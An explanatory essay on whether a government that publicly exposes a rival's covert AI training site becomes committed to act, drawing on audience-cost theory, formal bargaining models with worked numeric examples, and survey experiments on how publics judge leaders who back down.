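# Audience costs of exposing a rival's secret program

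## The claim that exposing a secret program commits the government that exposes it

Governments sometimes publish what their spies have learned about another country's secret weapons, facilities or research. Scholars and officials disagree about whether doing so commits a government to act. Some argue that a leader who exposes a rival's hidden program takes on an obligation to stop it, much as if the leader had announced a limit and promised to punish anyone who crossed it. Others regard disclosure as a form of pressure that leaves the leader free to do nothing more. The practice is becoming routine, at least in the United States. Scott (2024), in *The Strategic Disclosure of Intelligence Requires Stronger Guardrails*, reported that the office of the director of national intelligence was getting requests to lower the classification of secret material every day, up from one or two a month.

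Suppose a government discovers that a rival state is training a very large AI model at an undisclosed site. (Training a model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.) This is a covert AI project, a state-backed effort to build advanced AI whose existence, scale or purpose the state hides from others. Hiding one is feasible. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes data centers in mines or excavated caverns, with their own power supply and construction disguised as mining. Hiding one in an ordinary industrial building is even easier, since the chips can arrive in normal shipments and staff can come and go unnoticed.

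The government that found the site would probably have built its case from several kinds of evidence. Satellites can detect construction, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges them unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from any other kind. Electricity use is also inconclusive. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and a hidden site of about that size would blend in among them. Intercepted network traffic may show the pattern of a large training run. Sensors may pick up the vibration of cooling machinery, though that method is suited to confirming a suspicion, not to searching a whole country. The government would therefore be inferring what the building is for, partly from sources it would rather not reveal.

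A government that discovers a rival's secret program can keep quiet and go on watching. It can warn the rival in private, which lets the rival stop without anyone noticing. But a private warning is also easy to defy, as Riemer and Sobelman (2019) point out in *Coercive Disclosure*. Or the government's leader can show photographs of the program on television.

### Exposure, threats and red lines

The television address is a public exposure, which is a government's deliberate, official release of information about a rival's secret program. The government that releases it is the discloser. Riemer (2020), in *First an Inch, then a Mile*, requires official approval, which excludes unauthorized leaks. A leak that a minister approves but nobody signs is harder to classify. It informs the public just as well, but Riemer observes that a disclosure in a government's name marks that government as the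 challenger, limits its ability to deny anything and invites a counter-move. An anonymous briefing does much less of this, and no leader takes a public stand by giving one, so for the question of commitment it belongs with unauthorized leaks.

A private satellite company might also find the site and photograph a large building with a lot of cooling equipment, without any government saying anything. An official statement could still change the politics afterwards. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, a review of Austin Carson's book on covert war, stresses that knowing something differs from acknowledging it, and that states keep up "open secrets" that fool no one because acknowledgement has political consequences of its own. A leader who has exposed the program in an address can no longer claim to be uncertain about it.

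A threat is a different kind of statement because it concerns what the speaker will do. Robinson, Diehl and Pack, in *Crossing the Red Line*, sort threats by purpose. Deterrence tries to keep things as they are (do not start building), while compellence tries to change them (stop building, usually by a certain date). A red line, which is a publicly stated limit with a warning that crossing it will bring a response, can serve either purpose. Yoel Guzansky explains in *Thin Red Lines*, a 2013 essay from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that a clear red line also constrains the side that draws it, because the enemy can test whether that side will act. A vague line leaves open when and how that side will respond.

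By this measure, an exposure is not a red line. The statement "There is a hidden training site in this valley" describes the rival's conduct, not what the exposing government will do next. That government cannot break the statement as it could break a promise, though the statement may turn out to be false.

The difference shrinks if the discloser drew a red line earlier. Robinson and colleagues mention that states may draw one around concealment itself. In that case, revealing the site amounts to announcing that the rival has crossed the line, and the discloser is then due to respond as it promised. If the site is already running, it is too late to deter it, so any demand that goes with the exposure is compellent. Robinson and colleagues note that success is easier to recognise in compellence, because the target has to comply with something specific. Failure should be easier to recognise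 as well, which gives the leader's critics clearer evidence to cite.

Red lines bind leaders through audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for taking a public stand and then not following through. The best-known formal version of the idea is in Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Fearon's later blog post for The Monkey Cage, *"Credibility" is not everything but it's not nothing either* (2013), counts among these costs the domestic damage from making "implicit or explicit threats" and then backing down. Leaders may incur audience costs deliberately, a tactic known as tying hands, because a rival has reason to believe a threat that would be painful to abandon. This gives them coercive leverage, the ability to change a rival's conduct by making it expect harm if it continues. The drawback, in Fearon's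 account, is that the prospect of audience costs can incline a leader to use force where the leader otherwise would not.

If people hear an implicit threat in an exposure, the ordinary theory of audience costs applies unchanged. Otherwise, the leader has no promise to break, and the pressure to act must come from something else.

### How exposure might bind both governments

Nilsson (2025) states the claim directly in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, a report from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. Governments that take public stances based on disclosed intelligence may unintentionally limit their options, and may be unable to negotiate or de-escalate without losing credibility. But Nilsson's example is intelligence released to justify military posturing or a public ultimatum, and an ultimatum would bind a government with or without the intelligence. Exposure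 can bind a government by itself only if a longer series of conditions holds.

1. The exposure informs the public. Surveys from before and after would show this if people who had never heard of the site came to believe that it exists and is dangerous. The step fails if they already knew, or do not care, or do not believe their government. Disbelief is a real possibility with an AI site, because the photographs would show something like a warehouse and the public would have to take the rest on trust. What the discloser cannot do is speak to the rival alone. Scott argues that the home public is always part of the audience for released intelligence, whatever the government intends.

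2. The public expects a response. The thing to look for is people asking for action that no leader has promised. It also matters what they ask for, since a public that would be content with sanctions or a call for inspections has not pushed anybody toward war. The chain stops at this point if most people shrug and conclude that rivals do this sort of thing.

3. Inaction becomes costly for the discloser. Fearon's post offers a test that carries over well. Voters may be glad to have avoided a war and still think less of the leader who talked it up, so their approval of restraint does not show that the cost was zero. One has to ask whether the leader would have done better never to have spoken. For exposure, that means comparing a leader who reveals the site and does nothing with a leader who stays silent and does nothing. If both fare equally well, exposure has bound nobody. Minutes and diaries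 count as evidence too, because a leader who expects to be punished may act on the expectation. And voters are not the only audience: Riemer warns that repeated disclosure without consequences can suggest to the rival that it enjoys a de facto "immunity area".

4. The rival's own public is watching. A demand that the rival could have met quietly now looks like submission. Huw Dylan and Thomas Maguire, in King's College London's *Why are governments sharing intelligence on the Ukraine war with the public*, warn that exposing covert activities "risks entrenching or exacerbating positions" where the aim was moderation. The best support for this step would be a rival refusing in public what it had been ready to discuss in private. A rival that censors the news, denies everything and then shuts the site would count against it. Denial even has its conveniences, as a government that never admitted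 to having the site need not explain why it closed.

5. Both governments lose room to retreat. The extreme case is lock-in, the point at which backing down costs a government more than escalating. An audience cost can be real and fall far short of that. Fearon's advice to a leader whose threat would be ruinous to carry out is to "take the hit". Convincing evidence of lock-in would be a compromise that both sides would have accepted before the exposure and rejected afterwards because of it. Escalation after an exposure proves much less. A government may publish its intelligence because it has already decided to act, and then the publicity is a product of the decision.

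The last of these problems is the hardest to avoid, because governments choose which programs to expose and when. One step can also succeed while another fails. Exposure could commit the discloser while the rival continues without embarrassment, or it could make the rival more determined while the discloser's voters forget the matter within a month. Secrecy prevents the process from starting. In Winter-Levy's summary of Carson, it insulates leaders from hawkish pressure at home to respond to a provocation.

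### Inconsistency, inaction and concealment

People can punish a leader over the hidden site for quite different reasons.

| Cost | What the audience punishes | How it would arise over the hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency cost | A gap between the leader's words and deeds | The leader said that the site must close, and a year later it is still running |
| Inaction cost | Doing nothing about a danger the public knows of, whether or not the leader promised anything | The leader promised nothing, but voters have seen the photographs and want something done |
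| Concealment cost | Having known of the program and hidden it | A newspaper reports that the leader knew for two years and kept quiet |

*Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016) describes the inconsistency cost as the traditional audience cost and separates it from a belligerence cost, which voters impose on a leader for threatening force in the first place. A leader who reveals the site without threatening anyone should escape both, provided that voters take the statement at face value. Much of the research on audience costs is about threats, and a finding that voters punish broken threats does not show how they would treat a leader who only published photographs.

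A government can face the inaction cost without having promised anything, so this cost is more likely to bind one that has worded its disclosure carefully. But a leak or a commercial satellite picture would also produce it, if people found the evidence convincing. If the site would have come to light within the year anyway, the government that exposed it only brought the pressure forward by some months. This is plausible given Scott's observation that secrets have a shorter life than they did in the Cold War, in large part because analysts working from open sources uncover them independently.

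The concealment cost is a cost of staying silent, so it gives a leader a reason to speak. The leader has to weigh it, weighted by the chance of discovery, against the cost of speaking and then failing to act. If discovery is likely enough, silence may constrain the leader more than speaking would. When the story breaks, the leader faces both the inaction cost and the concealment cost, and has lost the chance to decide how the public first hears of the site.

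### Pressure without a promise

A government could reply that publishing what it knows already penalizes the rival, so it owes nobody anything further. The rival has to move the site or defend it, look for the source of the leak and explain itself to partners it has misled. Riemer thinks that the sense of having been penetrated can also damage trust among the people who share the secret. Riemer and Sobelman call this use of intelligence "coercive disclosure" and hold that it need not include an explicit threat of action. The discloser can also leave the next step to others, for instance by calling for international inspectors. A leader who says only that the world ought to know about the site fulfills that commitment by disclosing it.

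This position is reasonable and consistent with the definition of an exposure, but it is weakened by Riemer and Sobelman's view that the disclosure is also an implied "informational threat". They add that if a state has a record of striking first, revealing an adversary's plans could signal a coming attack. Voters at home can draw that inference as easily as the rival can. A government that relies on sounding dangerous to its rival will have trouble sounding uncommitted to everyone else, and it loses some of its leverage if the rival also thinks it is uncommitted.

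Exposing a program may also commit the government later, if the rival carries on. Nilsson thinks disclosure alone is unlikely to deter a committed adversary, and Riemer and Sobelman (2023), in *Coercive Disclosure*, the journal version of their argument, accept that it can fail against an opponent that is determined or resilient to public pressure. If the hidden site were still running six months after the broadcast, the government would have to live with a danger it had publicised or say what it intended to do about it. Saying so would draw a red line, committing a leader who had promised nothing in the original address.

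## Formal models of commitment by one side and by both

Political scientists use small mathematical games to work out when taking a public stand commits a leader to it. The best-known games model threats, mostly over territory, rather than secret programs. But they specify the conditions under which a leader can't back down, so one can replace the threat with an exposure and see what changes.

### A contest of waiting

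Fearon's 1994 model treats a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest won by whoever holds out longer. Two states want the same prize. At every moment each can attack, back down or hold on, and holding on escalates the crisis. If either attacks, both get the payoff of war, which is worse than never having had the dispute. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the state that backed down incurs an audience cost, which grows for as long as the public confrontation lasts. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, reworks the same game and suggests that the cost grows because a leader who keeps up a hard line gradually convinces voters and foreign governments that it is sincere, and so has more to lose by dropping it.

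Suppose the prize is worth 10 to each state and each would lose 6 in a war. (These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is Özyurt's.) State A has an attentive public, and its audience cost rises by 2 a week, while State B's rises by 1. After three weeks A would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, and from then on it will not back down. B reaches that point only after six weeks. If both governments know all this, the crisis ends on the first day. B can see that in week three A will no longer back down and that B will then have to give way, at an audience cost of 3, so it gives way at once and avoids that cost. A has no reason to quit earlier, because it only has to last three weeks to win. The leader who would suffer more from backing down gets the prize without a war.

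In Fearon's model, each government knows how much it would mind a war but, like real governments, has only a rough idea of how much its opponent would. A government that would not mind fighting much never backs down, but one that would mind may still hold out for a while, hoping the other side quits first.

Özyurt calculates how quickly such bluffers give up in a version of the game where some governments are stubborn by nature and the rest can bluff. If the prize is worth v and a government's audience cost grows by k each week, its audience cost for backing down after t weeks is k·t. Waiting a moment longer adds to that cost, so it is worthwhile only if the opponent might quit in the meantime, which would bring the government the prize and spare it the k·t. The gain and the loss balance when the opponent quits at the rate k/(v + k·t). With the numbers above, B has to quit at a rate of 20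 percent a week at the start, and A at only 10 percent. By week three the rates have fallen to 12.5 and about 8 percent. Bluffers mostly leave early, so if two governments are still facing each other after several weeks, each has better reason to think that the other is not bluffing.

In Fearon's account, audience costs let leaders learn what an adversary really prefers. His model also predicts, to many readers' surprise, that once a crisis has begun, publicly visible differences in military strength or in the interests at stake have no direct effect on who backs down. The outcome depends instead on which side has the stronger domestic audience, which Fearon argues is usually the democracy.

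Fearon's model does not apply to a dispute over a secret program until somebody makes the dispute public, because neither government's audience cost grows while they argue in private. Once the site is exposed, on a date the discloser chooses, both sides' costs begin to grow. If the discloser has an attentive public and the rival controls its press, Fearon's result supports exposing the site, since the discloser will be the first to reach the point where it cannot back down, and the rival should anticipate this.

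Özyurt shows that this advantage can reverse. Suppose each government initially believes there is some chance that the other is the stubborn type. B's bluffers quit faster than A's, so each week that B stays in the contest is stronger evidence of stubbornness than a week that A stays, and B's reputation grows faster. If B's reputation started high enough, A does better to give way early. The reversal happens when the odds that a state is stubborn exceed the ratio of the prize to the cost of war. With a war cost of 6, the probability that a state is stubborn must be above five in eight if the prize is worth 10, but only above one in three if the prize is worth 3. A loud public at home may therefore not help a government in a dispute over something minor, or against a rival with a reputation for never yielding.

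Özyurt also separates the level of audience costs from the speed at which they rise. A higher level always helps, but faster growth may not. Exposing a secret program could produce a higher level or faster growth. A shocking broadcast creates most of its audience costs in one evening, whereas a story that newspapers return to every week raises them slowly. Özyurt offers the result as one reason why leaders make firm public threats in some crises and avoid them in others. For example, Britain warned Argentina seriously over the Falklands in 1982 but had made only mild threats to Iran in the Abadan oil crisis of 1951. These cases are consistent with the result, but also with other explanations.

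### Tying hands and sinking costs

The idea of tying one's hands is older than that of audience costs. According to the political scientist Dan Reiter, the economist Thomas Schelling developed it in the 1950s to explain how the United States could make distant commitments believable. Schelling and others had in mind binding treaties, small forces stationed in harm's way, and even handing the decision to a computer. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) contrasts tying hands with sinking costs, in which a leader does something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops, and cannot recover the money whatever happens next. A leader who ties hands loses nothing unless the opponent issues a challenge and the leader fails to respond.

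The supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* sets out the order of moves. A defender and a challenger each privately know how much they value what is at stake. The defender chooses how large a signal to send, and the challenger sees it and decides whether to challenge. The game ends if there is no challenge; otherwise, the defender decides whether to fight.

Slantchev (2014) assigns numbers to a similar game in lecture notes from *National Security Strategy*. Here the leader who sends the signal also starts the crisis. For this challenger, winning is worth 10, giving in is worth −10, and leaving things alone is worth 0. A war against a weak defender is worth −12 to a weak challenger and −1 to a tough one. The weak challenger would rather give in than fight, so its threat is a bluff. If escalation itself costs money, 11 for the weak challenger and 5 for the tough one, even a victory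 would leave the weak challenger at −1, so it leaves things alone. Anyone who does escalate must be tough, so the defender gives in and there is no war. If escalation costs the weak challenger only 7, it still bluffs some of the time, but the defender resists with a probability of 3 in 20, down from 1 in 2 without the expense. The risk of war falls to about a third of what it was.

A public promise changes what the weak challenger would do if the defender resisted, but spending money in advance does not. In Slantchev's example, the promise adds an audience cost of 6, so the challenger would now lose 16 by giving in and still lose 12 by going to war. It would therefore fight. The defender gives in because it would lose 10 by doing so and at least 12 by fighting.

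But suppose the defender also has a public of its own and would lose an extra 6 by giving in. It would then lose 16 in total by giving in, more than it would lose in a war against either kind of challenger. If the challenger has already committed itself, the two fight, although each would have preferred to leave things alone.

In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they do not create a cost and then fail to respond to a challenge. They also do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands carries a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that the bluffing result is a puzzle, because the logic behind it does not seem to operate in every real case. If leaders sometimes blunder into commitments they will not honour, a model without bluffs will understate how often exposures are not followed by action.

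Exposing a program involves both sunk costs and costs that tie hands. The discloser may lose the agent or the intercepted cable that led it to the hidden site, and this cost is sunk because it is the same whether or not the discloser acts. The inaction cost ties hands because it falls only on a government that does nothing. A rival that sees the discloser give up a valuable source learns that the discloser cares about the program, but cannot infer that it will act, because the sunk cost does not commit it to anything.

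Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair. One is the reducible cost, which a government has already incurred but can offset by carrying out its threat. The loss of a source may be such a cost, since a government that shuts the site down has less need of somebody inside it. In Quek's experiment, American adults read about a country that threatens war over a territory and judged whether it would follow through. On a scale from 0 to 10, a penalty of 2 for not following through made the threat no more believable than a penalty of 0, but a penalty of 10 did make it more believable. Foreign intelligence services may judge threats differently from ordinary Americans, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a rival would take a small inaction cost seriously.

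### Threats that the target can obey unseen

Governments often threaten each other in private, although both of Fearon's models suggest that a government with a serious complaint should go public, because a private threat does not tie its hands. In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) explains this with a game in which both the sender of a threat and its target have a domestic audience, and the sender can choose between speaking publicly and privately. Secrecy makes the threat less believable, but it also makes giving in easier for the target's leader by protecting them from punishment at home. These two effects can cancel out, in which case a private threat that the target only partly believes compels it as well as a public threat that it fully believes.

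Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off between public and private threats. The target loses 4 if it gives way, another 1 if it does so in front of its own public, and 6 if it is attacked. If the sender makes a public threat that it will certainly carry out, the target must choose between losing 5 and losing 6, so it gives way. If the sender makes a private threat that it has a 70 percent chance of carrying out, the choice is between losing 4 and an expected loss of 4.2, so the target again gives way. If the added loss from public humiliation is 3 instead of 1, the private threat still works, but the public threat fails because the target would lose 7 by giving way and only 6 by defying the sender.

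Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, summarizes Kurizaki's result as saying that states threaten in private to avoid arousing public feeling in the country they are threatening. Trager also mentions the political scientist Anne Sartori's separate argument that private threats can be credible because a government that wants others to believe it next time has a motive not to bluff this time. Together, the two arguments weaken the presumption that only a public statement can influence a rival.

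Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the dispute between the United States and Britain over the Alaska-Canada border, which came to a head under Theodore Roosevelt. A single case chosen to illustrate a model is weak evidence for it. The logic does apply directly to hidden programs, however, because a government that has never admitted to having one can back down quietly with about as little political damage as possible, and exposure removes that option.

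### When both sides commit in public

Fearon's and Kurizaki's models both rely on the two sides not knowing each other's intentions. Tarar and Leventoğlu's *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (2009) shows that public commitments can cause a war even when both sides have complete information. Their model also lets the two sides divide what they are fighting over, which Fearon's 1994 model does not.

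Suppose, again with invented figures, that the two sides dispute a piece of territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 0.1 from fighting, whoever won. Each can therefore expect 0.4 from war and should accept no less, so any split that gives the first side between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war. The first side's leader now promises the nation at least 0.55, in such strong terms that accepting less would be worse than war. If the other side has made no promise, it will offer 0.55, and the first leader will have gained more territory through the promise without revealing anything new. But if the other leader also promises at least 0.55, the two promises add up to at least 1.1 and no split can satisfy both. The result is war, even though each leader had good reason to make the promise if the other did not.

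Tarar and Leventoğlu see this as a reason to negotiate in secret, where neither leader can make such promises to the public. They add that leaders may say something cannot be divided simply to get a larger share of it. That matters for a hidden program because the rival could run the site at half its size, stop certain kinds of work there or let inspectors in, even though "the site must close" sounds like a demand with no middle ground. Their model also allows the two sides to compromise instead of going to war.

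*Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, a follow-up draft by Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), reintroduces private information. A dissatisfied state knows whether it is resolved, but its opponent must make an offer without knowing. The resolved state can prove its resolve through a public commitment, but only by committing to so much that no acceptable deal remains, and it then goes to war. If it committed to less, the unresolved state would copy it to get the same good offer.

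They also find that a moderate public commitment can prevent a war without revealing information, by making low offers less attractive to the opponent. Suppose a dissatisfied state would settle for 0.3 of the territory if it is unresolved and 0.5 if it is resolved, and the opponent expects 0.4 from a war. The opponent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the state is resolved. If it offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 when the offer is accepted and gets 0.4 when the offer is rejected, for an average of 0.52. If it offers 0.5, it keeps 0.5 for certain. It therefore makes the low offer, and war follows 60 percent of the time. If the state instead publicly commits to at least 0.4, whichever type it is, the low offer has to rise to 0.4. The average from that offer falls to 0.48, so the opponent offers 0.5, which both types accept.

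Both papers treat public commitment as a means of coercion, so its effect depends heavily on how much the leader demands. A leader who exposes a program and demands inspections might get them, but demanding that the rival shut the whole program down by spring would lead to a fight.

### The same logic applied to exposure

None of these papers models the exposure of a secret program. The following adaptation is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

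The rival's hidden site does harm h to the discloser. The discloser can act against the site, by sanctions, sabotage or force, at a cost c. Acting removes a share s of the harm. If the discloser exposes the site and then does nothing, it pays a, which covers the inaction cost and any inconsistency cost that its wording has created. Once the site is public and the rival carries on, doing nothing costs the discloser h + a, and acting costs it the harm that remains plus c. The discloser therefore acts if

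s·h + a > c.

The rival loses v by giving up the site, plus b if it has to do so in public, and loses d if the discloser acts. A rival that carries on and meets no response loses nothing. Facing a discloser that will act, the rival concedes if

v + b < d.

Let h = 10, s = 0.5, c = 7, v = 4 and d = 6. Acting removes 5 of the harm at a cost of 7, so a government that has not exposed the program does not act, and its payoff is −10. After an exposure, the government will act only if a is above 2, and the rival will concede in public only if b is below 2. If the rival concedes, the harm disappears.

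| Choice | Will the discloser act? | Will the rival concede? | Discloser ends at | Rival ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | No (5 is less than 7) | No | −10 | 0 |
| Exposure, a = 3, b = 1 | Yes (8 is more than 7) | Yes (5 is less than 6) | 0 | −5 |
| Exposure, a = 3, b = 3 | Yes (8 is more than 7) | No (7 is more than 6) | −12 | −6 |
| Exposure, a = 1 | No (6 is less than 7) | No | −11 | 0 |

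With a = 3 and b = 1, exposure works exactly as its advocates hope. The discloser has bound itself, the rival sees this and closes the site, and nobody has to act. The discloser never pays its inaction cost of 3. (This is a nuisance for anyone testing whether audience costs exist, because the ones that work best leave no trace.)

With a = 3 and b = 3, both sides are locked in. The discloser would lose 13 by backing down and 12 by acting, and the rival would lose 7 by conceding and 6 by refusing. Both would have done better with a quiet closure, which would have left the discloser at 0 and the rival at −4. But the rival had no reason to close the site quietly, because before the exposure it could see that the discloser would not act. The threat becomes believable only after the exposure, when the rival loses more by conceding than by refusing.

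When a = 1, the discloser takes no action after exposing the program, and the rival continues it. The public disapproves, leaving the discloser 1 worse off than if it had kept quiet.

A government will seldom know b in advance. If it has to guess and a = 3, exposing the site beats silence whenever the chance that the rival concedes is above one in six. This threshold is low enough that a government could reasonably expose the site even while expecting a confrontation, which matches Fearon's 1997 finding that tying hands does better on average but carries more risk. The threshold rises steeply with c, the cost of acting. If c were 20, closer to the cost of a real war, the discloser would need an inaction cost above 15 to be bound at all, and exposure would be worthwhile only if the rival were more than 60 percent likely to concede. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox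 and Gibilisco estimate a much larger model of repeated crises and find a related temptation, in which higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes because it expects the other side to back down.

The risk of discovery also lowers the value of silence, from −10 to −11.5 if the chance of discovery is 50 percent and the concealment cost is 3. The empty exposure, at −11, is then the better choice, although it does nothing about the site. Lock-in, at −12, is still slightly worse than silence. A leader in this position publishes to avoid the concealment cost, and a rival that took the publication as a sign of coming action would be wrong.

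That sum leaves out the demand for action that a leak would also bring. With a = 3 and b = 3, a leak would force the leader to act after all and end at −15, including the concealment cost. The average of this and the −10 from a silence that is never discovered is −12.5, so even an exposure that ends in lock-in is better than waiting.

Instead of publishing or staying quiet, a government can warn the rival privately. In the example, the rival ignores the warning if it knows the discloser's costs, because the discloser would not find it worthwhile to act without an angry public. If the rival is unsure of those costs and thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that the discloser would act anyway, it closes the site quietly, whatever the value of b. This is Kurizaki's argument applied to the example.

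The discloser can also threaten to publish. When b = 3, the rival would lose 4 by closing the site quietly and 6 after an exposure, so it should give in if it believes the threat. Publishing leaves the discloser at −12, so the threat is not believable if silence is worth −10 or even −11.5. It becomes believable if a leak would also bring the demand for action and silence is worth −12.5, so a leader who expects the secret to come out has more leverage in private.

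The discloser can also expose the site and demand only that the rival halve it. The rival then gives up 2 instead of 4, and even with b = 3 its total loss is 5, which is less than 6, so it accepts. The discloser ends at −5, far better than lock-in and better than silence. This works only if the discloser's own public will accept half, which is less likely if the leader has spent the broadcast describing the site as an intolerable danger.

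### What the result depends on

The example leads to escalation only because a is above 2, and publishing photographs does not guarantee that. The public has to read the exposure as something like a promise, or care enough about the danger to punish inaction without one. If the photographs alone produce an inaction cost of 1, and a sentence saying that the site must close adds an inconsistency cost of 2, the leader is committed only because of that sentence and could have left it out. If the photographs alone produce a cost of 3, careful wording will not prevent the commitment. The algebra cannot show which case is more common, but surveys and historical cases can provide some evidence.

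The rival has to see that the discloser has bound itself. If b = 1, a rival that is certain of a response concedes, because it loses 5 by conceding and 6 by carrying on. A rival that puts the chance of a response at 80 percent expects to lose only 4.8 by carrying on, so it carries on. The discloser then acts because it was bound, and the result is the confrontation that the low b should have prevented. A government would have this problem if its earlier exposures had led to nothing, or if the rival misread its domestic politics.

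The rival must also still be able to stop, and to gain something by stopping. Exposure cannot prevent work that is already finished, and even an unfinished program is hard to give up if the rival expects punishment regardless. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* distinguishes a state's threat to fight if challenged from its assurance that it will otherwise hold back. Threats are useful in many situations, while assurances matter only where war would result without them. The exposed site with b = 1 is close to such a situation. The rival saves just 1 by conceding, so it will refuse if the chance that the discloser will attack anyway is more than one in six. An angry public makes the threat more believable and the assurance less so, since voters who want the rival punished may not care that it has closed the building.

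A rival with an AI site would also have difficulty showing that the work has stopped, because it can invite cameras into an empty hall and run the same chips somewhere else. If the discloser cannot tell whether the work has stopped or moved, it may keep acting against a rival that has complied, or accept a concession that removes none of the harm.

The example also holds c and s fixed, and exposure could shift both. Allies who have seen the evidence may join in sanctions, which would lower the cost of acting. But publication also warns the rival, which can disperse the equipment or dig deeper. Suppose this cuts the share of harm that the discloser could remove from 0.5 to 0.3. With a = 3, acting is no longer worthwhile (3 + 3 is less than 7). The discloser's payoff is then −13, which includes the full political penalty for inaction, because its own announcement has made action too ineffective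 to be worthwhile. This is the worst result of any exposure in the example. The example also leaves out how other countries react to learning that somebody has cheated, which is central to Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson's explanation of why governments hide violations they have detected.

The discloser's cost of inaction, a, and the rival's cost of conceding in public, b, are fixed here, whereas in Fearon's 1994 model audience costs grow over time. Suppose a rises by half a point for every month that the site keeps running after the broadcast, and b rises by a quarter of a point. The discloser passes its limit of 2 after four months, when b is only 1, and the rival gives in. If b instead rises by a full point a month, after two months the rival is no longer willing to concede. The discloser could still drop the matter then and end at −11. Two months later it would rather act, and it ends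 at −12. Between those dates, the discloser can still limit its loss by dropping the matter, provided it notices that the rival will no longer concede.

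## Survey experiments on how the public judges inaction

Exposing a rival's secret program commits a government to act only if its public would object to the rival going unpunished. Political scientists have measured such reactions with survey experiments, in which people read different versions of a story and then rate the leader in it. Researchers assign the versions at random, so a large gap between the groups' ratings must come from the difference between the stories. Real crises do not allow such a clean comparison, partly because leaders who expect voters to punish a retreat avoid making threats they might have to abandon.

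Most of these experiments involve an explicit threat of force, so they apply directly to exposure only if people hear a promise in it.

### The price of a broken threat

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using surveys of the American public. Respondents read about a foreign country invading its neighbour. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to intervene and then did not. Approval was 16 percentage points lower for the president who made the empty threat. The drop was larger if the president had escalated further before backing down, for example with a display of force. It appeared throughout the population, and especially among politically active people, who have the most influence on policy.

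*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) used almost the same story with 2,226 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The sample was therefore younger, more male and better educated than the country as a whole. Each person read one of six versions of the story.

| What the president said first | What the president then did | Approval |
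|---|---|---|
| The United States will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The United States will send forces if the attack continues | Sent none | 29% |
| The United States will send forces if the attack continues | Sent none, citing new information | 65% |
| The United States will send forces if the attack continues | Sent them | 53% |
| The United States will stay out | Sent forces | 41% |
| The United States will stay out | Sent forces, citing new information | 51% |

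A president who dropped a threat without an excuse got 22 points less approval than one who had said all along that the country would stay out, although the United States did nothing in either case. A president who went in after promising to stay out got 12 points less approval than one who went in after a threat. Levy and colleagues conclude that people care about consistency itself, whichever way the leader breaks it. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) casts some doubt on this. It repeats the experiment with responses from the summer of 2021 and again finds a penalty for dropping a threat, but none for breaking a promise to stay out. Levy and colleagues had already suggested that people might forgive breaking such a promise because they take "we will stay out" to mean "for now".

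A leader who reveals the hidden site could use this by adding that the government plans no military action. Voters should then expect less, and the leader could still reverse the statement later with little or no loss of public approval. But the rival hears the same statement and may feel safer.

The figures also give a rough idea of the inaction cost. Everyone in the survey knew about the invasion, and 51 percent approved of a president who stayed out as promised, compared with 53 percent for one who sent troops as threatened. Doing nothing was about as popular as fighting, as long as the president's actions matched his words. If people reacted the same way to the exposure of an AI site, a leader who only published the photographs would be under little pressure to do more.

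Voters might well react differently to inaction over a hidden program. The invaded country in the experiment was unnamed and presumably far away, while a hidden program could look like a danger to the voters' own country. The president who stayed out had also announced this as a policy, which sounds more deliberate than saying nothing about what comes next. With about 370 people reading each version, the true gap could be several points larger or smaller. An average near 50 percent may also hide a minority that feels very strongly about inaction, and a leader who depends on that minority will pay attention to it.

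To know whether a threat commits a leader, one has to compare dropping it with carrying it out. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, object that Tomz showed that audience costs exist without weighing them against the political damage of going to war. They ran two large experiments on representative samples and measured approval at every outcome of a crisis, including war. They found that the size of the audience cost depends on the president's rhetoric. In Levy and colleagues' survey, 53 percent approved of a president who carried out a threat and 29 percent approved of one who dropped it, which is a strong incentive to fight. But Levy and colleagues deliberately left out how the fighting went, so respondents had read nothing about casualties or defeat. A leader deciding whether to bomb a rival's data center would have to consider how voters would feel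 after the rival hit back, when approval might be lower than it would have been after a retreat.

### What people are punishing

A leader who is careful when exposing a rival's secret program makes no threats, and so has no word to break. It therefore matters whether people dislike leaders who back down for breaking their word or for something else, such as weakness or incompetence.

Tomz's comparison combines the inconsistency cost with the belligerence cost, because the president who retreats has made a threat and broken it. Kertzer and Brutger ran an experiment to separate the two and concluded that the traditional experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the cost varies considerably with the leader's constituency.

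Levy and colleagues' figures can be separated in a similar way. The gap between staying out and carrying out a threat (51 against 53 percent) shows how much people minded the belligerence, and the gap between carrying out a threat and dropping it (53 against 29 percent) shows how much they minded the inconsistency. On those numbers, the broken threat explains the whole penalty and belligerence added nothing to it, so Kertzer and Brutger's warning does not seem to apply to this sample. Both results could be right if the samples had different mixtures of hawks and doves, because the hawks' approval of a fight can cancel out the doves' dislike of it. In that case, a president with hawkish supporters has more to fear from exposing a program and doing nothing than one whose supporters never wanted a confrontation.

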